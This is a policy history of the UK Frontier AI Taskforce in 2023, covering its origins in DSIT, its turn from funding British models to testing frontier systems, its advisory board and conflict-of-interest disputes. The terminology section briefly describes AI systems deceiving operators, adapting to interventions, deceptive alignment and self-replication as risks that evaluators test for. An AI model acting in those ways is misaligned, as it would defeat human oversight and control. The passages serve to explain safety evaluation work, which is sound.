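# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce as a route from safety researchers into government

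## What the Taskforce was and how it fitted into government

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a unit of the British government that lasted from April to November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, set it up with £100 million to strengthen Britain's position in foundation models, the large general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Within months it had become a research team that tested these systems for dangerous abilities. At the end of the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park that November, it became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

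The Taskforce's chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. Like Hogarth, the researchers he recruited came into government from outside the civil service. Some had worked at AI companies such as DeepMind, others at universities or at non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which study how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm.

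### Timeline

- 24 April 2023: Sunak and his Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announce the Foundation Model Taskforce and its £100 million. Matt Clifford, chair of the state research-funding agency ARIA, advises them while they look for a chair.
- 12 June: Hogarth's appointment begins. The government makes it public on 18 June.
- 7 September: the government renames the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth publishes a first progress report and names an Expert Advisory Board.
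- 26 October: Sunak announces that Britain will have an AI Safety Institute.
- 30 October: Hogarth publishes a second progress report, with 11 partner organisations on its list.
- 1 and 2 November: governments and AI companies meet at Bletchley Park. On the second day the Taskforce becomes the institute.

That makes a little over six months. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave its age as 18 weeks, because Hogarth counted from around his own arrival.

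The institute took over the Taskforce's safety research and testing, along with Hogarth, the research team and the advisory board, according to its founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT kept the rest of the Taskforce's mission, which was to find new uses for AI in public services and to build up British capability. The institute now has about 200 staff, according to a 2026 AISI job notice. The government moved it to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet in July 2026.

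### The terms

The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Its examples were the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini. It excluded narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because they cannot do a wide variety of tasks. DSIT's definition for the institute was broader and included narrow systems with high potential for harm.

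An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. ARC Evals, an American non-profit that became one of the Taskforce's partners, had worked on such tests with OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies released their systems. It looked for "autonomous replication and adaptation", which roughly means a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. DSIT's officials wrote that the institute would not use its tests to declare any system safe.

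In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail or cause harm to find its weaknesses. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social effects of AI who joined the Taskforce's work that autumn, had led efforts for a large public red-teaming of generative AI models at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. For example, the Collective Intelligence Project, another Taskforce partner, has a project on publicly sourced "constitutions", in which members of the public help write the principles that a developer then uses to train a model.

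Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. DSIT listed abilities that might lead to this, including deceiving human operators and adapting to their attempts to intervene. The Taskforce worked on this risk with Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests for deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want while they are checking it but has other aims.

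### A start-up under the department's rules

The background note to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) describes the Taskforce as "functionally a part of" DSIT, a ministry that Sunak had created that February. Hogarth called it a start-up inside government, but legally it was not one. No Act of Parliament established it, and the department's annual accounts included its spending.

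Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant), was the accounting officer, the official who answers personally to Parliament for a department's spending. DSIT's ministers carried the political responsibility. The usual Treasury controls applied, so the Taskforce needed the same consents as any other part of the department. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written ministerial statement of 19 September, records that the researchers worked beside a dedicated team of civil servants, and that a senior responsible officer, the named official who answers for a programme, oversaw that team and reported to Munby.

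Hogarth could therefore raise an obstacle with the Prime Minister, but Munby and the officials under her kept the power to commit public money. Every contract with an outside organisation had to go through people whose job was to apply the department's ordinary rules.

Some of those rules applied to Hogarth himself, who kept his job at Plural throughout. DSIT's register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, shows that he had held investments in four companies directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three at a price fixed as of June 2023, so that he would gain nothing from events after his appointment, and arranged to take no personal profit from Stability AI. He also sold a stake in Faculty, a British AI company that the department had judged out of scope and that later became a Taskforce partner. He agreed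 to take no part in procurement decisions on companies in which he had a financial interest.

### What "modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce" meant

From the first announcement, ministers compared the new body to the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. In the UK government's 18 June press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, they promised "the same agility and delegated authority", which had a fairly exact meaning for the vaccine unit.

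According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), the government created the Vaccine Taskforce because it feared that the civil service lacked the knowledge to secure a vaccine quickly on its own. The unit brought industry experts, academics and officials together inside the business department. About 80 of its 202 full-time-equivalent staff came from outside the civil service. Its chair, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, reported directly to the Prime Minister and was accountable to neither the business nor the health department. Bingham had insisted on this. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the two departments were at odds, and that she expected ministers and officials to interfere if she did not have the Prime Minister's authority.

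The government also eased the approval process. The Treasury let the business department approve single investments of up to £150 million on its own authority, up from £70 million, and the Cabinet Office raised its limit for commercial decisions from £10 million to £50 million. For bigger proposals, the department's investment committee took seven to nine days instead of the usual four weeks, and a panel of ministers from four departments then decided together. Officials still had to write a full business case each time.

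Even so, the ministerial panel, not Bingham, made every key spending decision, and the unit was formally accountable through the usual civil service procedures, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*. Bingham's authority came from her expertise and her access to the Prime Minister.

Much of this reappears in the AI body. It too had an outside chair with a line to the Prime Minister, a senior responsible officer under the accounting officer, an expert advisory board and recruits from beyond Whitehall. But Hogarth also had a line to the departmental minister, whereas Bingham's had bypassed the departments. There is less evidence of special spending limits. By September the promise of delegated authority appeared alongside a statement that the Taskforce "plays by the same rules as the rest of government", and neither of Hogarth's progress reports mentions a raised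 limit or a shortened approval. Officials may have sped things up informally. A raised limit would in any case have mattered less, since the AI Taskforce's entire £100 million was less than the business department could approve for a single vaccine investment without going to the Treasury, and the vaccine programme's first business case came to £5.2 billion.

The two bodies also needed different things. The Vaccine Taskforce spread large orders across seven vaccines because most candidates were likely to fail. The AI Taskforce needed a few dozen scarce researchers and access to private companies' models, and money was not its main advantage in securing either. Hogarth admitted in the second progress report that government could not match what AI companies paid. The vaccine model could, however, give the AI Taskforce standing, because researchers considering an offer and companies considering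 a request knew that the Prime Minister supported it.

Ministers cited the vaccine unit again in July 2026, this time as a model for a new and separate AI Taskforce that is to spread the use of AI through public services. They did so in *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the UK government press release that announced the institute's move.

### Ollie Ilott and the civil service team

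Officials in the Office for AI, a DSIT policy team under Sam Cannicott, began setting up the Taskforce before Hogarth arrived. Hogarth, the chair, came from venture capital and needed someone who knew how Whitehall worked. By September the Taskforce had its own director, Ollie Ilott, who came directly from running the Prime Minister's domestic private office. He had earlier led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic and worked on the Brexit negotiations.

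Ilott's job was to lead the civil servants and build the organisation that the scientists would work in. Hogarth, who said he was "still learning how to speak 'civil service'", praised Ilott's skill at recruiting and shaping teams and compared his energy to that of General Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project. Ilott stayed on as a founding director of the institute and by August 2025 was acting head of all AI work in DSIT, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

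Nate Burnikell, the Taskforce's head of safety and now the institute's chief strategy officer, had also worked in the central COVID-19 team run jointly by No. 10 and the Cabinet Office. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser on AI, played a key part in setting up the institute and became its director in August 2026. Some of the Taskforce's speed probably came from its officials, though accounts of it tend to focus on the scientists. These officials had recently learned, in the pandemic, how to set up a new unit in weeks, and could have done the same for a team of quite different scientists.

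### What the newcomers can take credit for

The order of events partly shows how much of what followed depended on the people and organisations that the Taskforce brought in. Sunak had committed the £100 million in April, before there was a chair. By the time the government announced Hogarth's appointment in June, it had also announced the summit, and the leading AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models. Most of the advisers and researchers whom Hogarth presented in September joined after that, so their work for the Taskforce cannot explain these decisions. They could affect narrower things, such as which risks the team tested for and how competently, what the delegates at Bletchley Park saw, and whether the team was good enough to be worth making permanent.

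Two of the people whom Hogarth presented were involved before he arrived. Clifford, the advisory board's vice-chair, had been advising the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary on the Taskforce since April, and may have influenced their decisions before Hogarth arrived. Nitarshan Rajkumar paused his doctorate to join DSIT in April 2023, at Donelan's invitation, and was the only frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 people when Hogarth arrived. Hogarth credited him with having "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts on AI safety. If Hogarth is right, Rajkumar's position in the department that spring may have given him more influence than a whole team had in the autumn.

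It is also Hogarth's word. His two progress reports are the fullest contemporary account of the Taskforce, but he wrote them partly to recruit, since both invite readers to apply for jobs. It is easy to check the names and partnerships in them against other records. It is harder to check how much influence the researchers had, because we can't know what would have happened in 2023 if DSIT had hired only generalists. The best available substitute is to compare each result with what ministers had already decided, and with what officials, the security services and the companies could have done without the researchers.

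## How a fund for building British models became a team for testing risks

When ministers announced the £100 million on 24 April 2023, they meant to spend it on building and using AI. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said the money would go into "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", with the first public service pilots expected within six months. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities, which roughly meant that its public services would not depend entirely on foreign companies' models. In *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), the law firm Akin Gump took the plan to be for British models that would rival ChatGPT.

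When the UK government announced Hogarth's appointment on 18 June, it said the Taskforce would "lead vital AI safety research". Sunak still hoped for better public services, but the announcement no longer included the pilots or the word "sovereign". On 7 September Hogarth wrote that the Prime Minister had asked him for a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Five days later he told a House of Lords committee that he was spending the money mainly on recruiting AI researchers.

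From the start, ministers had talked about safety as a way to get AI adopted. In April Donelan said that the Taskforce would prioritise "safety and reliability" so that the public and businesses would trust AI enough to use it. In September Hogarth was worried about a different problem, that models could make cyberattacks and biological threats worse. Even a model reliable enough for a hospital to buy could pose these risks.

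The original aims remained at first. At the Lords hearing, published as the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), Baroness Harding asked Hogarth whether he was now working on risks rather than opportunities for Britain. "No, not at all", he said. "It is a sequencing challenge." He said he had chosen to start with national security risks and would build up the other areas in parallel. The following week, in a statement to Parliament reprinted by Parallel Parliament (2023), ministers said the new name acknowledged the Taskforce's role in evaluation, but they still described the £100 million as money to help Britain adopt safe AI. Hogarth's team never reached the later work, because DSIT kept the public-service work when the institute began that November.

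### From March to June 2023

The original plan also came partly from researchers. In December 2022 the AI Council, outside experts who advised the government, wrote to the Science Minister asking for a plan to "secure advantage in Large Language Models", according to *AI Council*, a Cambridge web page on the group's work. In March 2023 the government promised a taskforce on foundation models as part of the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and defence policy. Tech Monitor reported that analysts hoped this would lead to a British language model. In an April briefing paper the AI Council again asked for more "national capability in foundation models".

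In a white paper on AI regulation published in March, UK officials wrote that the Taskforce would build British capability and help the country benefit from the technology. They mentioned existential risk only briefly, as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a new central team would monitor, and did not connect it with the Taskforce. Even so, a researcher on a programme run jointly by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) called the passage encouraging. Officials also noted that developers were exploring ways to use alignment theory in their models, and that government would need to work closely with AI researchers. They had therefore raised both existential risk and the need to work with researchers before the Taskforce had any money or staff.

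In mid-April, the *Financial Times* published an essay by Hogarth, who was then a private investor. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes his warning that God-like AI could be "beyond our control or understanding" and could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. He urged AI companies to invest more in alignment research, to cooperate instead of racing, and to accept some government oversight. Ministers announced the £100 million less than two weeks later, but their announcement included none of these warnings or proposals. They knew his views when they appointed him in June, and they are unlikely to have chosen him to run a programme of chatbots for public services. His appointment is therefore good evidence that by then they wanted the programme to address the risks of AI. The evidence that his essay changed their minds is much weaker.

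On 24 May Sunak and Chloe Smith, who was standing in as Technology Secretary during Donelan's maternity leave, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. A joint statement the same day, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks from disinformation to "existential threats". The Taskforce was now to work with the companies to improve public services, and also to develop approaches to AI safety that other countries could draw on.

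TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a livelier account, based on two people with knowledge of the meeting. After polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to discuss the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit and got each of them to agree that his government could test their models before release.

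The dates make TIME's account hard to explain, because the declaration, which the Center for AI Safety organised, came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The executives may have signed it earlier, and Sunak may have heard about it in advance. But TIME published the account more than a year and a half later, and its sources may have merged this meeting with later conversations. The government's statement confirms that the group discussed existential risk but not who raised it, which matters a good deal for explaining the change.

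More than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed the declaration, a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". The next day, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the British government as "keenly light touch". That was right about regulation, because a team that tested models by agreement with their makers was compatible with a light touch.

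The government then moved quickly. On 7 June, during Sunak's visit to Washington, it announced a summit to agree ways to "evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI". Its press release, copied in Business News Wales' *UK to Host First Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), referred to the experts' warning of the week before. According to Inquirer Technology's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), officials were already talking about "frontier systems", three months before they added "frontier" to the Taskforce's name. On 12 June Sunak told London Tech Week that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models. Six days later the government named Hogarth as chair, almost eight weeks after the April announcement.

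### Rajkumar and Clifford

Nitarshan Rajkumar had been a researcher at Mila, the Montréal AI institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, and had about three years' experience of frontier AI when Donelan recruited him. He was the Technology Secretary's adviser on AI policy, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's biography, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, credits him with co-founding the AI Safety Institute and co-creating both the summit and Britain's supercomputing programme.

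It is not entirely clear when Rajkumar started. Hogarth wrote that he joined DSIT in April 2023, but when Rajkumar left in August 2024 he said he had spent two years on this work. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) also reports that he had advised DSIT and its predecessor for two years. He may have been rounding up from 16 months, or he may have advised officials before he paused his doctorate. If he was there in 2022, he could have worked on the white paper and the original plan for the Taskforce, as well as the change of plan. The March 2023 Budget already included funding for one of the projects he listed, a computing facility for researchers called the AI Research Resource. That fits an earlier start, though he could also have joined a project that others had begun.

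Clifford and Hogarth both paid tribute to Rajkumar when he left, and Clifford said that few people deserved more credit for the growth of the government's AI expertise. Neither said what Rajkumar had advised in May and June 2023, or which decision would have gone differently without him. Donelan, who had recruited him, was on leave in those weeks, and the known decisions came from Downing Street. Rajkumar probably shaped how DSIT understood the problem and what it asked for, but there is less evidence that he turned the Taskforce towards safety.

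Matt Clifford's part is also hard to pin down. Clifford writes on his website that he "led the design work" for the Taskforce. TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024) has him helping to design it in the spring of 2023, and the April press release says only that he would advise on its development. All three put him there from the beginning, but in the spring of 2023 the Taskforce was still supposed to pay for infrastructure and public-service pilots. Designing that body would not make him the designer of the safety team. On the other hand, he was warning about misuse before Hogarth took over. The IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns* quotes him telling TalkTV that people could already use AI to create "new recipes for bio weapons". (He later said that headlines about AI killing many people within two years did not reflect his views.)

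Henry de Zoete has a claim to credit too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Henry de Zoete* says he led Britain's approach to AI, including the summit and the creation of the institute. The three men may well have worked together on all of this, but their biographies don't show that each of them was indispensable.

### Why ministers changed course

In September 2023 Laurie Clarke offered one explanation for the change in the headline of a Politico article, "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who thinks that AI may well destroy humanity. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the big technology companies, cites Clarke's article in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* and argues that worries about existential risk often drew attention away from the harms of corporate control of AI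 and from enforcing existing laws.

Researchers worried about extreme risks had ways to reach ministers. Rajkumar worked in the department, officials had put existential risk into the white paper, and the announcement of the summit referred to the experts' warning. But the AI Council's members were experts too, and they had asked for something different. Their letter to the Technology Secretary in June 2023 appears to be the one that the Cambridge page lists as a "Letter Warning about Simplistic Narratives around AI". Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and former member of the council, told the Lords that he had chaired a group for DSIT to suggest projects for the Taskforce, including work with government call centres. None of the group's ideas concerned defence, and he wondered why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the security work. Ministers had heard competing advice from researchers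 and taken one side, so persuasion by researchers cannot fully explain the shift to testing risks.

The companies had a motive to encourage the change, because voluntary testing suited them better than binding rules and a government concerned with future catastrophes might pay less attention to their market power. Their chief executives also met the Prime Minister for about an hour just before the policy changed, while the AI Council had no such meeting. Clifford was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had invested in Entrepreneurs First, the start-up investment company that Clifford co-founded.

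If TIME's sources are right, Sunak brought up the risks himself, which surprised the executives. He also asked them to let a government examine their unreleased products, which they had reason to dislike. The companies may have influenced him mainly through what they had already said in public. People building the technology had signed a statement that it could kill everyone, which could have alarmed a prime minister without any lobbying. Clifford now leads international affairs at Anthropic, and ACOBA's *Business appointment application* (2025) records that Sunak applied to become a paid senior adviser there. These later jobs are a fair reason to look harder at the companies' influence, but they are not evidence of what happened in 2023.

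Sunak's wish for an international role explains the timing better. He announced the summit on a trip to see President Biden, where he had to answer why anyone should listen to a "mid-sized" country (Verdict, 2023). The following week he told technology leaders that he wanted Britain to be the home of AI regulation (Alliance News, *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation*, 2023). After the summit, Clifford told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that in the summer the team would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

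Ministers had already wanted Britain to lead the world in April, but their aim then was to build models rather than test them. The cost of models gave them a practical reason to change. Clifford told the MPs of a rumour that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had cost about $60 million to train. Ben Brooks of Stability AI gave the Lords a figure of about $100 million. Clifford expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times the $60 million on the models of 2024. The Taskforce's £100 million might have paid for one model that was out of date by the time it was finished, but it was plenty for a testing team, which no other government had. Ministers did not give this as their reason, but it would have been a strong argument for anyone in Downing Street who wanted Britain to lead.

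Sunak's ambition is probably why there was a summit and a British body to go with it, but it does not explain why he chose safety over, say, AI in medicine. To choose safety, he needed to hear from people he took seriously that the danger was real, and in May both researchers and company leaders were telling him so. Of the three explanations, the one with the weakest evidence is that companies asked for the new policy. If Rajkumar had stayed in Cambridge and Hogarth had turned the job down, Sunak would quite likely still have held a summit on AI safety and asked for access to models.

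Hogarth had more influence over what happened next. In June, safety research was the most urgent of the Taskforce's several tasks, and ministers had not said whether it would do the testing itself or pay others to do it. By September, he was building a team of researchers inside government and had postponed nearly everything else. He told the Lords that "we" had chosen that order of priorities, and a different chair might have spent the summer on the public-service pilots.

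Hogarth announced the Expert Advisory Board in September, too late for it to have persuaded ministers to take catastrophic risks seriously. Bengio, one of its members, may have influenced them earlier, as one of several hundred people who signed the extinction declaration in May.

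## The advisory board: who sat on it and what they could influence

Hogarth named the first seven members of the Expert Advisory Board eight weeks before the summit and said others would follow. They were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, three senior national security officials, and Clifford, who was already preparing the summit. The government also called the group the External Advisory Board, although only the two researchers and the doctor came from outside government.

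### The seven members

Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's language models. When he joined the board, he said that companies were investing massively in making AI more capable and too little in protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats*. He could judge whether a research plan made sense, and his scientific reputation, the widest on the board, probably helped Hogarth recruit.

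Christiano was the alignment specialist. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and, as the OpenAI Foundation notes, did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, became one of the Taskforce's first partners. He knew from ARC's work how to test a company's model for dangerous abilities before release.

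The three security officials were Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security. Collins had spent 18 years in the civil service. The government's announcement added "IYKYK" ("if you know you know") to his entry, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. Van Someren had been a technology entrepreneur and investor.

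These three had access to knowledge that the AI researchers lacked. If a model gives correct advice about growing a pathogen, a tester who wants to judge how much that matters has to know which steps an attacker would find hard and what help is already available, and some of that is secret. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023) argued that only governments could run national security evaluations, because they require "very sensitive knowledge".

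Stokes-Lampard was a practising GP who had chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Hogarth wanted someone who knew what happens when patients diagnose themselves with ChatGPT before seeing a doctor. In a statement published by the University of Birmingham, where she is a professor, she said she was "relieved that health and care are being factored into the thinking". Her expertise was closest to the Taskforce's original purpose of improving public services, but Hogarth had postponed most of that work, so she may have had less to advise on than the other board members.

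Clifford, the vice-chair, was one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit. He could take a board member's suggestion straight into the summit preparations, though he could have done much the same without a seat on the board.

At Hogarth's hearing before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023), Baroness Harding pointed out that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Another witness had just praised the Warnock report, which prepared the way for Britain's law on embryo research, and Harding reminded Hogarth that Mary Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist. Hogarth asked for patience because he was 11 weeks into the job, and said the security risks were urgent. He also offered Stokes-Lampard as someone with a different point of view. That was a weak answer, because a GP can describe how patients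 use a chatbot but has no special claim to speak for people whom an algorithm has treated unfairly. Harding told him he seemed to be building a "single-discipline task force", and he replied that bringing AI researchers together with security experts was a first step.

### What the board could decide

An advisory board in a British department gives opinions, which ministers and officials may ignore. It cannot normally spend money, sign contracts or give orders to civil servants. The Ministry of Defence, for example, has an AI ethics panel that brings in outside experts several times a year. The ministry states that the panel has no decision-making authority. There is no sign that the Taskforce's board had more power. Formal authority remained with DSIT's ministers and its permanent secretary, Sarah Munby.

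Descriptions of the board's job were brief. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer, DSIT minister Camrose (2023) said the board would "help to guide" the safety research before the summit. The trade association techUK wrote in its notice on the Frontier AI Taskforce that members would share evidence-based advice in their own fields. In its announcement, the University of Birmingham promised an "active role" that extended to public services and the effects of AI on society. These descriptions do not establish how often the board met or how involved its members were.

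DSIT does not appear to have published terms of reference or minutes for the board, and there seem to be no public freedom-of-information replies about its meetings. In October 2023 an MP asked for the terms of reference of both the AI Council and the Taskforce. Scully (2023), replying for the government in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, gave the length of a council member's term but no terms of reference for the Taskforce.

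Another DSIT board had been more open. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a unit that worked on how public bodies use data and algorithms, had an advisory board whose members came through the standard public appointments process. It published minutes of the board's last meeting, on 5 September, with a list of attendees (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023). DSIT closed that board on 9 September, two days after Hogarth announced his. According to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, the department made no public announcement and said it would consult a broader group of experts "beyond a formal Board structure". Scully described a similar plan for the AI Council's former members. DSIT was therefore moving away from formal boards, which may be why it published so little about Hogarth's. GCHQ's director also sat on Hogarth's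 board, which would have been another reason for discretion.

Without minutes, outsiders cannot trace any decision to the board. Stokes-Lampard's statement is the fullest account by a member, but it dates from her appointment and describes only what she hoped to do. The timing suggests the board had limited influence as a group. On the day he announced it, Hogarth also announced the Taskforce's research director, its first partner organisations and its concern with cyber and biological threats. He may have consulted some members privately over the summer, but the board as a body came too late to make those choices.

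The members probably mattered more as individuals than as a group. Keast-Butler could lend the Taskforce GCHQ's experts, and Christiano could tell Hogarth which tests had worked on earlier models. Hogarth could have got much of this help without a board, since GCHQ would presumably have helped a unit that reported to the Prime Minister, and the staff of ARC Evals knew as much about their tests as Christiano did. But the board gave the researchers and the security officials a reason to talk to each other early. Hogarth told the Lords he thought Bengio, Christiano, Keast-Butler and Collins had never sat on an advisory board together before, which is very likely true.

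### Was it a board of alignment and forecasting researchers?

Of the board's seven members, only Christiano had made his career in alignment. Bengio was worried about the same risks as Christiano but had made his name in deep learning. None of the seven was a professional forecaster, meaning someone whose main work is making predictions and checking their accuracy.

Christiano came closest, since he has written about the pace of AI progress and put numbers on his fears. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that he had once put the chance of AI development ending in doom for humanity at 50%. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI might fully automate AI research in anything from several months to several years. In November 2026 he put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10%,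 according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Both 2026 estimates came three years after he joined the Taskforce's advisory board, so they are weak evidence of what he told Hogarth in 2023.

The Taskforce's forecasting came mainly from Hogarth, who had tracked the field's progress every year in the *State of AI* report. He told the Lords that the computing power used for a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years and might grow by up to another factor of a million in the next ten. He expected about ten models on the scale of GPT-4 by the middle of 2024, up from one when OpenAI trained it. Asked whether AI was overhyped or underhyped, he said underhyped, because people are bad at imagining exponential growth.

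A similar worry appears in the institute's mission, which Donelan said was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, though there is no evidence that a board member suggested this wording. Avoiding surprise requires some idea of what is coming. But the institute's main tool was the evaluation, which measures what a model can do now. A forecaster would also have had to estimate how quickly the results would change.

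### The conflict-of-interest charges

In October 2023 The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, published a briefing on the Taskforce's outside experts. Byline Times published a version as *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. Both argued that the experts had too many ties to big technology companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The movement's donors had paid for much of the early research on AI safety. The Citizens thought these ties explained why the summit was about extreme risks instead of harms that AI was already causing.

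Most of the facts concern money and past jobs. The most serious are about Christiano, because he was advising a body that had taken on his own organisation's evaluations team as a partner. He had also worked for OpenAI, whose models the Taskforce was going to test. Byline Times asked DSIT whether he still had a financial interest in the company and got no reply. The Citizens also cited a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism. Christiano was then working for OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy and living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The Citizens found these 2017 ties in a disclosure that Open Philanthropy had published. By 2023 Karnofsky was an adviser to ARC.

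Christiano's overlapping roles are documented, but neither The Citizens nor Byline Times offered evidence that he helped to choose ARC Evals. The team had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so Hogarth had an obvious reason to approach it whoever was on his board. Byline Times also pointed out that Christiano was a director of Ought, a non-profit that took $5 million from a fund belonging to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. This has no clear connection with anything the Taskforce did.

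The charge against Clifford was that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founders of DeepMind, had invested in Entrepreneur First, the company he co-founded. They invested in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022. Clifford therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with both men, one of whom ran a company that the Taskforce would test. But the investments did not give him a stake in DeepMind, and The Citizens did not identify anything he had done for the two men in return.

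Bengio's institute, Mila, had received about $10 million from Google in three grants since 2016. He had also co-founded Element AI, which the software company ServiceNow bought in 2020. ServiceNow agreed to pay $10 million to key employees including Bengio, kept him as a research adviser, and sold its services to British public bodies. The Citizens asked whether these links had "any role to play" in his appointment but did not answer. Bengio's standing in the field is enough to explain the appointment.

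Both publications also named David Krueger, who was working with the Taskforce but was not on the board. The Citizens listed about $2.3 million in grants to him from funders linked to effective altruism. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" the money, which makes it sound like income, though researchers usually spend such grants on staff and students. Christiano was the only one of the board's seven members whom either publication called an effective altruist, and neither made any charges against the three security officials or Stokes-Lampard. This weakens the claim that the movement had captured the board. The board was also formed too late to explain the turn towards extreme risks.

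Hogarth had earlier told the Lords that he and Munby had gone through every one of his investments, and that there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then selling valuable shares to do it. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, advised him to make the arrangements public for his own protection. When she followed up in writing, Munby (2023) replied that the signed agreement was commercially sensitive and would stay private. In the same letter, dated 19 October, Munby wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding, so the work was apparently unfinished four months after Hogarth started.

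DSIT later published the main terms, including the names of the companies. Besides the sales and the ban on procurement decisions, Hogarth had agreed to keep the Taskforce's private information from his outside interests and to stay out of decisions by Plural, his venture capital fund, on investing in companies directly within the institute's scope. With these strong protections, DSIT dealt with a real conflict of interest, but until it published the terms, the public had only Munby's assurance that it had done so.

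Much less can be checked about the advisers' interests than about Hogarth's, because DSIT does not seem to have published a similar register for them. The Frontier AI Taskforce promised that all appointments would follow DSIT's normal conflicts policy, and that the usual rules on later jobs would apply when they ended. When Byline Times asked what this meant in practice, the department did not respond. IBTimes UK reported that the members were serving as individuals and that there was some restriction on procurement, but its wording leaves unclear whether advisers had to stay out of decisions on contracts or their organisations were barred from winning them.

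The appointments have a good practical defence. Few people in 2023 had worked on the most advanced models, and most of them had done so at the leading companies or with money from the same few donors. Hogarth told the Lords that he had found ten such researchers for his own team and that the private sector was offering people ten times the pay. A rule against such ties would have excluded most of the people who knew how to do the tests. The more open board that DSIT closed that week had similar ties, as its members had included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. This defence explains why DSIT appointed people with conflicts, but it does not justify keeping their interests private. A short public register would have answered the question about Christiano and OpenAI.

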